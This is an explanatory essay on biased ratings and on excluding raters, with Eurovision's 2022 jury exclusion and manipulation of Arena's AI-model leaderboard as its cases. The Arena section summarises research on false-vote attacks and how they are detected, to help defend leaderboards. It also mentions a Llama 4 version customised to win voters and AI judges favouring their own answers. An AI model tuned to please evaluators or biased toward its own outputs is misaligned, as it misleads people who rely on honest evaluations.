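People with strong feelings are often more likely to respond. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) shows how this distorts an average. Suppose half of a hotel's guests would rate it 1 and half would rate it 2, the highest score. If every dissatisfied guest posts a rating but only a quarter of the satisfied ones do, the average approaches 1.2 instead of 1.5 as the number of guests grows.

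They propose two corrections, both of which require the organiser to know the lowest response probability of any potential rater. If he also knows how many people could have responded, as with students on a course, he fills in the missing ratings with a mixture of the lowest and highest scores, weighted towards whichever is more common among the ratings he has. In simulations this came close to the best possible result unless nearly everyone took part.

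If he doesn't know the number, he calculates the lowest and highest true averages that could have produced the ratings he sees, and takes the midpoint. For the hotel, these averages are 1.06 and 1.5, so the estimate is 1.28. This is closer to the truth than 1.2, but most of the error remains. Asking a random sample of guests and following up with those who don't reply would reduce the error further.

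## Carrying out an exclusion and checking its effect

An organiser who sees the ranking before deciding whom to exclude can often choose the winner. The Kemeny ranking of the seven ballots is A C B D. Removing the two colluders, r6 and r7, changes it to A B C D. Removing r4 and r5 instead gives B A C D, and removing the two perfect raters, r1 and r2, gives C D B A. The organiser could defend removing r1 and r2 on the grounds that their ballots are identical.

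But the ballots of r6 and r7 are identical too. If he had announced beforehand that he would remove all identical ballots, he would have had to remove all four, and the ranking would still be A C B D. This is a poor rule for short lists, but he couldn't have used it to make C win.

### Five steps

An organiser can protect both the raters and the result by working in this order:

1. Write down the exclusion rule before seeing the ranking.
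2. Collect evidence about raters that doesn't depend on the ranking.
3. Decide what, if anything, will replace the lost answers.
4. Publish the ranking with and without the excluded raters.
5. Let excluded raters appeal and, where possible, return.

A written rule states which tests count, where the cut-off is and who applies it. This stops the organiser from adjusting the cut-off until his favourite wins. If he discovers a kind of cheating that the rule doesn't cover, he can replace the items' names with random codes and let somebody who hasn't seen the ranking decide whether to exclude the rater, because that person can't tell which items an exclusion would help.

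Suitable evidence for excluding raters includes wrong answers to comparisons with known answers, impossibly fast answers, and several accounts collecting their pay in the same place. Disagreement with the final ranking should not be used, because removing dissenters makes any result look better supported. If agreement is the only evidence available, the organiser can judge raters by how they ranked half of the items and apply the exclusions only to the ranking of the other half. Nobody then loses a vote merely for opposing the winner, though a minority with different tastes may still be excluded.

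Excluded raters who speak only for themselves usually don't need to be replaced. But if each rater represents a department or a country, removing a ballot leaves that group without a vote. The best substitute is a new ballot from another member of the group. The organiser can also use the average of similar raters' ballots, but this gives those raters extra influence. If he chooses between these options after seeing the ranking, he gets another chance to influence who wins.

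Publishing the rankings with and without the excluded raters shows whether the exclusion changed the result. If the rankings agree, the remaining dispute is about the excluded raters' reputation and pay. If they differ, the result is only as reliable as the evidence for the exclusion.

Appeals are necessary because more than half of the raters who fail a common test can be competent. Someone who did not make the decision should hear the appeal, and the rater needs to see the evidence while the result can still change. Ending the exclusion on a fixed date, or retesting the rater, limits the harm from any mistake that the appeal does not correct. For example, the EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest organisers tighten measures to ensure voting integrity* (2014) introduced a penalty of up to three years' exclusion for a broadcaster whose country benefits from irregular voting. The EBU had cancelled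 suspect public votes in the 2013 contest but found no evidence that any broadcaster was involved, so the penalty could fall on one that had done nothing wrong.

### Sensitivity checks

The simplest check is to remove each rater in turn and recalculate the ranking. On the seven ballots, C leads D by 5 to 2, but the margin in each of the other five pairs is one vote. Removing a rater from the winning side of one of those five pairs leaves a tie. Every rater is on the winning side of at least one of them, so excluding any rater turns at least one win into a tie.

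| Rater removed | Pairs left tied | Orders that tie as the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| r1 or r2, honest | 4 | 8 |
| r3, honest with one pair wrong | 3 | 5 |
| r4, honest with one pair wrong | 5 | 12 |
| r5, random | 2 | 3 |
| r6 or r7, malicious | 1 | 2 |

Removing r4 does the most damage because his ballot matches the Kemeny ranking, so he is on the winning side of every pair. An organiser who correctly removes r6 but misses r7 still needs a tie-break to choose between A B C D and A C B D.

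Another check is to compare the exclusion with random ones of the same size. There are 21 ways to remove two of the seven raters. A comes first in 12 of them, C in six and B in one, and the other two leave A, B and C tied for first place. Since A loses sole first place in nearly half of these exclusions, a change of winner would not be evidence that the excluded raters had distorted the result. With a large crowd, the organiser can try excluding a few hundred random sets of raters. If his exclusion changes the ranking much more than these do, the excluded raters had something in common, which could be collusion or a shared opinion.

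He should also try slightly stricter and slightly more lenient cut-offs. If the winner depends on whether the pass mark is six or seven out of ten, he should say so when he publishes the ranking.

### The fewest votes that change the winner

The most demanding check looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to public rankings of language models. Their largest set of votes on such models had 57,477 votes and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to a question. There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two of those votes.

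Their search avoids trying them all:

1. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side.
2. It picks the two models with the closest scores, one inside the top group under study and one outside. To study first place, the top group is just the leader.
3. It estimates how much removing each vote would narrow the gap between them, on the assumption that the effects of separate votes simply add up.
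4. It removes the votes with the largest estimated effects and fits the model again.
5. If the two models haven't changed places, it moves on to the next closest pair.

The second fit ensures that every reversal the search reports is real. But the search can miss reversals, so finding none doesn't prove that a ranking is safe. The search takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

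The table shows how many removals were enough to make the first and second models change places.

| Votes | Judges | Removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
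| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In each of the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, one of the two leading models had unexpectedly lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing such a loss changes a model's score the most because the Bradley–Terry model sets scores so that expected wins equal actual wins. Removing a loss to an equal opponent lowers a model's expected wins by 0.5, but removing a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time lowers them by 0.95, so its score rises almost twice as much. A filter that deletes surprising votes would therefore delete the most influential ones, and the leader might then be whichever model had suffered more upsets.

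Random removals did far less harm. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, or about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, the leader never changed. An exclusion unrelated to which model won should have a similar effect, but one that happens to favour a close rival can change the leader by removing only two votes.

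Reporting uncertainty helps less than one might expect. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that let models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap, but removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place.

MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, and rankings are generally harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. If only a few votes separate the two leaders, the organiser should call it a tie, whether or not he has excluded anyone.

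### Eurovision 2022

The EBU had to publicly defend its removal of the six national juries. Each jury had five music professionals, whose combined ranking gave 12 points to the first song, 10 to the second, and 8 down to 1 to the next eight. The public vote in each country awarded points on the same scale.

On 19 May, five days after the final, the EBU explained the exclusion in a statement that Wiwibloggs (2022) reprinted in full. In the second semi-final, four of the six juries ranked the other five countries as their top five. A fifth jury had all five in its top six, and the sixth ranked four of them as its top four and placed the other in its top seven. The 15 remaining juries ranked four of the six countries among their bottom six.

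A jury that ranked its 17 rivals at random would have a 1 in 6,188 chance of putting five given countries in its top five. Juries don't rank at random, and neighbours often like the same music. But before the semi-finals the EBU groups countries with similar voting records, and the six countries came from four different groups. Shared taste is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a deal is a likely one.

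The statement also set out five questions for identifying irregular votes: whether the result reflects the taste of other juries, whether there are visible voting patterns among the jurors, whether the jury followed the rules, whether other countries repeat the pattern, and who benefits. Votes count as irregular if the answer to more than two is yes, the EBU's voting partner confirms it and an independent monitor agrees. The wording is careless, because a yes to the first question would clear a jury and the last isn't a yes-or-no question. Unusual taste also counts against a jury under the first question, so the evidence isn't fully separate from the outcome.

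The EBU also removed the six juries' votes from the final. Its evidence came from the semi-final and so didn't depend on who was winning the final, but the statement describes no irregularity in how those juries voted there.

### Substitute scores and objections

To keep the balance between juries and the public, the EBU gave each of the six countries a substitute jury result. According to Eurovisionworld, this is the average result of the other countries in the same pot. Montenegro's came from Albania, Croatia, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovenia. A list published by Wiwibloggs shows that Georgia and Azerbaijan shared a pot with Armenia, Israel, Ukraine and Russia. The EBU had barred Russia from the contest, so both substitutes came from the juries of Armenia, Israel and Ukraine, each of which in effect gained about two thirds of an extra vote.

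The substitutes' top choices differed from those in the real votes. 1TV's *Romania's Eurovision team questions why the EBU modified its jury result* (2022) reported that Romania's 12 points for Moldova went to Ukraine instead. Broadcasters in Georgia and Azerbaijan said their juries had given 12 points to Ukraine, but the substitutes gave 12 to the United Kingdom. The UK finished second with 466 points and Spain third with 459, according to The Independent's *Eurovision voting irregularities leave countries 'furious' after original scores 'disregarded'*. The UK received 24 points from these two substitutes, more than three times its 7-point lead, so the substitution may have decided second place, depending on how many points the removed juries had given the UK and Spain.

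Excluding the six juries' votes probably didn't change who reached the Eurovision 2022 final. The EBU published those juries' original semi-final votes, and a fan put them back into the totals. That Eurovision Site's *The EBU released a statement about the voting irregularities at Eurovision 2022* (2022) reported that the same ten countries still qualified. The visible changes were further down, where San Marino replaced North Macedonia in 11th place and Malta replaced Georgia in last.

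Romania's broadcaster, TVR, accused the EBU of having "changed the rules during the game", as Chirileasa reported in *Eurovision 2022*. The EBU replied that the contest's rules and voting instructions already allowed it to remove irregular votes and substitute others. According to Romania Insider's *Romania's public broadcaster responds to Eurovision vote-rigging accusation with own accusations*, TVR also argued that juries are independent and that it couldn't have known their scores in time, and complained that similar voting among Australia, Belgium and Sweden had gone unpunished. The comparison is weak for Sweden at least, whose high marks don't suggest a deal because nearly every jury liked its song. It received 222 of a possible 240 jury points in that semi-final.

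The objections about procedure are stronger. Azerbaijan's broadcaster said that the organisers had asked it, without giving reasons, to announce different results, and that it had refused (Azernews, *Azerbaijan's Public Television releases statement on Eurovision 2022 voting controversy*, 2022). The EBU said in a statement that it discussed the voting patterns with the broadcasters after the final and invited them to investigate. By then it had announced the winner, and it reconfirmed its decision within five days. The chair of the contest's governing board and the EBU's deputy director general had approved the exclusion, but the EBU's statement mentions no independent appeal.

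A substitute ranking can also be calculated incorrectly. In 2019 the EBU dismissed the Belarusian jury for revealing its semi-final votes and calculated substitute votes for the final, which its monitor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, approved. The EBU (2019) later admitted that human error had made the result incorrect. It corrected the points after the broadcast, but the top four countries kept their places.

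### Rule changes since 2022

In November 2022 the EBU removed juries from the semi-finals. Its *Voting changes announced for Eurovision Song Contest 2023* (2022) explains that a working group had looked for ways to protect the contest after the irregularities. Complete Music Update quoted a simpler reason from Sietse Bakker, a member of the governing board, who said that the problem had occurred in the semi-finals and that the public alone would choose nearly the same finalists. The change ended the trading of jury votes for places in the final, but it also took the vote away from every honest jury and left nothing to balance the public vote.

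The next dispute was about the public vote. Several broadcasters raised concerns about the 2025 result, citing Israel's unusually strong showing with viewers (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Israel says it follows the rules. According to Daily Sabah's *EBU reshapes Eurovision voting to restore audience trust*, the EBU discouraged "disproportionate promotion campaigns" by governments and other third parties for 2026, and brought juries back to the semi-finals. Juries grew from five members to seven, including at least two aged 18 to 25, and jurors had to sign a declaration that they would vote independently. Viewers could cast at most 10 votes per payment method, down from 20. In a secret ballot in December 2025, a large majority of EBU members agreed to go ahead with the contest under the new safeguards (EBU, 2025).

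The larger juries also made missing jurors easier to handle. In 2026 Czechia, Cyprus and Malta had only six jurors in both the semi-final and the final, and Luxembourg had six in the final. Eurovoix's *Eurovision 2026* (2026) reports that the EBU said the absences had personal or last-minute causes and that it had disqualified nobody. The EBU counted the votes of the six remaining jurors in each country, so it didn't need to calculate a substitute result from other countries' juries.

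## Public votes that rank AI models

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors may vote as often as they like, only votes on anonymous answers count, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Arena can't easily mix in comparisons whose correct result is already known, because visitors write their own questions and the choice between two answers is often a matter of taste.

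Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. By February 2026, Arena (2026) had collected more than five million votes. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that it raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena earns more than $100 million a year from selling evaluations, and its customers include companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't show that Arena is biased, but it gives outsiders a good reason to check its methods.

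Every major AI lab uses Arena's leaderboard, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). A high rank is good advertising, so developers have a motive to distort the rankings, as do gamblers who bet on them. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November* shows that 1,302 traders exchanged $514,000 in a market on whether xAI would have Arena's top-scoring model on 30 November 2025.

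### How few bad votes are enough

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced some of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with bad ones. They treated the original ranking as correct and tracked the rankings of three models. In one test, they made 10% of all votes random. In another, an attacker controlled 10% of the comparisons and voted for his chosen model whenever he recognised its answer.

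| Model | Original rank | Rank with 10% random votes | Rank with 10% of comparisons under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes favour no model in the long run, so it was luck that one model rose five places and another fell five. The moves were this large probably because neighbouring models had similar scores and few votes. The attacker's votes all push the same way, and he needs few of them. The three models appeared in fewer than 5,500 comparisons in total, so controlling 10% of these takes fewer than 550 votes. Smaller attacks were less reliable. When the attacker controlled only 1% of comparisons, one of the models he promoted fell two places.

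Honest voters can disagree so much that their votes look careless. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer-science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from −12 to 27. If Arena removed voters for disagreeing about individual answers, it would therefore remove many careful ones.

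*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a larger simulation, which used 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 people. The simulated attacker could usually tell which model had written an answer, and voted only when his target appeared. The table shows how many false votes he needed to move each of the top five models by one place.

| Rank and model | Votes it already had | False votes to raise it | False votes to lower it |
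|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ChatGPT-4o | 14,514 | – | 557 |
| 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20,071 | 696 | 454 |
| 3. GPT-4o | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 |
| 4. GPT-4o mini | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 |
| 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 322 | not tested |

Six of the eight moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. The total of 1.7 million votes offers little protection, because an attacker only has to shift one model's score past its neighbour's. In these cases, the attacker needed between 0.7% and 6.4% of the votes that the model already had. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and 126 to 259 false votes were enough to move one by one place. Huang and colleagues changed the leader in a smaller dataset by removing two votes. They also cite another study in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

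The simulated attacker needed 696 votes to raise Gemini from second to first place, but he had to look at about 45,000 comparisons to cast them, because most pairs didn't include Gemini. Arena can hinder an attack by limiting these comparisons or making each one harder to obtain.

### The cost of an attack

The 2025 paper estimates an attacker's total cost as

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{account} + N\,c_{action} + c_{fixed}.$$

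Here N is the number of actions (comparisons or votes), and m is the most actions one account can take without being blocked or noticed. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The fixed cost covers preparation, which the researchers put at no more than $440. If actions are free and unlimited, one account is enough and the whole attack costs about $440. Arena has always had some protection, so a real attack would have cost more.

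The next table applies the formula to the 45,000 comparisons needed to put Gemini first. The prices of $2 per account and one cent per comparison are invented for illustration.

| Defences in place | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Login, with at most 100 comparisons per account | 450 | $1,340 |
| The same, plus a test on each comparison that costs one cent to get past | 450 | $1,790 |
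| The same, plus a new question for every comparison | 450 | $100,350 |

Requiring voters to log in takes almost no effort from honest visitors, who already have an email address or phone number, while an attacker has to obtain hundreds of them. The requirement may still change the ranking, since people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous.

Limiting the number of comparisons per account forces an attacker to open more accounts. The paper suggests setting the limit at a typical level of honest use, such as the median, but this would restrict up to half of honest visitors. If the limit applies per day, an attacker can also save money by spreading the comparisons over more days. With a limit of 100 per day, 15 accounts can make 45,000 comparisons in 30 days, so he spends $30 on accounts instead of the $900 he would need to make them all in one day.

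Requiring new questions has by far the largest effect in the table because each one costs the attacker about $2.20 to prepare, by the paper's estimate. But it does little to stop a developer who can easily recognise his own model's answers. It also discards or discounts the votes of honest visitors who ask common questions.

The influence limiter, which gives new accounts little weight, would also make the rankings harder to manipulate. But it needs some known correct answers, and Arena has none for matters of taste.

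### Comparing a user's votes with the normal pattern

An account that votes for a month leaves a long record, which the organiser can compare with other people's. The 2025 paper proposes a likelihood test for this:

1. From past votes, the organiser estimates how likely an honest user would be to cast each of this user's votes.
2. He multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood L of the whole record, and calculates $T = -2\ln L$, which is larger for more unusual records.
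3. He simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and calculates T for each.
4. He flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as large.

Suppose honest users prefer the higher-ranked of two models 70% of the time. After ten votes, the test flags anyone who has chosen the lower-ranked model at least eight times, which a person voting at random does only 5% of the time. After 100 votes, the threshold is 42, and a random voter reaches it 96% of the time. A user with three votes can never fail the test, because an honest user has a 2.7% chance of choosing the lower-ranked model all three times. In the data behind the simulation, people cast only 3.5 votes each on average, so the test would reveal little about most of them.

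The test can also flag up to 1% of honest users, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322. Even if it caught all 450 of an attacker's accounts, nine tenths of those flagged could still be honest people. Arena has enough votes to do without theirs, but people with unusual tastes are more likely to fail the test, so removing everyone who fails would push the ranking towards the majority's view.

In the paper's experiments, the test identified attackers who always favoured their target and voted at random on other pairs, but it failed against those who imitated ordinary users. An imitator can use Arena's published scores to calculate how often a typical user would prefer each model, and vote accordingly on every pair that doesn't include his target. His record then looks normal except for the few votes that involve his target, and honest users also have favourites.

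### Publishing slightly wrong scores

The researchers' answer to the imitator is to add random noise to the published scores while keeping the true ones secret. Honest users vote on the answers they see, so their votes still follow the true scores. The imitator follows the published ones. The organiser can then calculate

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{votes if the user follows the published scores})}{P(\text{votes if the user is honest})}$$

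and flag users for whom this ratio is high. If both probabilities are correct, no other test catches more imitators for the same rate of false alarms.

Suppose 60% of honest users prefer model A to model B, but the published scores imply an even split. The imitator, who follows the published scores, therefore chooses A only half the time. On average, it takes about 225 votes on such pairs before his record is 100 times as probable for an imitator as for an honest user. If the published scores imply that only 40% prefer A, about 57 votes are enough. Doubling the distortion cuts the number of votes needed to a quarter, but it also ranks B above A instead of showing them as tied.

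In the experiments, more noise also made imitators easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks. An organiser who sells rankings, or whose scores settle bets, can't easily accept that inaccuracy. He could give each user a differently distorted ranking, but an attacker with many accounts could average their copies and recover roughly the true scores.

Perturbed scores also conflict with Arena's openness. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises that anyone can audit the leaderboard using published code and data. Arena releases only some of its votes, but an attacker could use them to estimate the true scores and ignore the perturbed ones.

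Neither the likelihood test nor the distorted scores can stop someone who hires many real people to vote. The researchers accept that such an attack is almost impossible to prevent, so they aim to make attacks expensive.

The researchers reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on the defences. The paper includes a note from Arena saying that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard at the time. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful imitator would be hard to notice.

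### Arena's filters and corrections

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes that affect which votes count and how much.

| Date | Change | Effect that Arena reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Keeps only a limited number of votes on the most repeated questions | Removes about 10% of votes |
| July 2025 | Strengthens the filter for questions that try to reveal a model's identity | Fewer than 4% of votes involve such questions |
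| July 2025 | Gives less weight to comparisons that appear often | Wider confidence intervals and more ties |
| September 2025 | Removes votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns | No figures |
| January 2026 | Applies its filters more consistently | Minimal changes in the rankings |
| March 2026 | Lets only the author of a prompt vote on the resulting videos | No figures |
| May 2026 | Counts votes on comparisons inserted into ordinary chats | More votes and narrower confidence intervals |

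Under the new weights, an attack may need a different number of votes than the 2025 simulation found. The weights give votes on rare pairings more influence, including false votes, but also limit what an attacker can gain by flooding a single pairing with votes.

The votes that Arena added in May brought two new biases. Models had an advantage if they appeared on the left or came from the same company as the model the user had just been chatting with. Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if the left-hand position is worth 0.1 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the model on the left beats an equally good one 52.5% of the time, and the correction removes this advantage from its score. Arena can do this without identifying the users who caused the bias or excluding anyone.

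In September 2025, Arena introduced a filter that excludes users whose votes it considers arbitrary instead of based on the quality of the answers. It hasn't published the test it uses, how many users it removes or how many of those are honest. The small effect of the January changes doesn't show whether the filters work, since there may have been few bad votes or the filters may have missed them.

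Replacing the public with AI judges would remove the problem of false accounts but introduce a bias towards the judges' own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers.

### When developers choose what to enter

A ranking can mislead even if every vote is honest. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena's ranking that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review and changed its policies.

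Developers can also test several unreleased versions and publish only the best. Suppose one tests ten equally good versions, with 1,000 votes each, and picks the one that wins most often. Luck alone will raise that version's apparent win rate by about 2.4 percentage points on average. The paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized this practice. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in, and promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

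Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before its release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after the release. The new votes remove an advantage that came from luck in the test, because the luck doesn't carry over, but a model that its developer tuned to please voters keeps its advantage. Pleasing voters may be a good reason to rank a model highly for popularity, but not for accuracy.

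### Defences that nobody has tested in public

Arena's current policy sets out detailed rules for models. For example, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard and must usually remain available for at least 30 days. The policy doesn't mention login, voting limits or how false votes are detected. For such details, the 2025 paper refers readers to an older document, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which is now marked as out of date.

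The little public evidence about the live system is old. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to Arena and got past its bot checks, casting only tied votes to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena was adding login and stronger bot checks when the 2025 paper appeared, but it did not announce a test of its defences against false votes in any research post it published between November 2025 and November 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know how much an attack on the present system would cost, or whether its filter for anomalous users can catch an attacker who imitates normal users.

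*Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) argues that leaderboards remain open to manipulation as long as they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, even if their organisers are impartial and act in good faith. It also points out that this model, unlike the Elo system used in chess, doesn't give more weight to recent results, so a false vote keeps its weight until the organiser finds and removes it.

Arena has a good reason to keep some details secret, because attackers could learn from a published threshold how far they can go. It could still let outside researchers add false votes to a private copy of its data and publish how many of those votes the filters catch and how many honest users they remove. In February 2026 it announced a programme to fund independent research on AI evaluation, which could pay for such a test.
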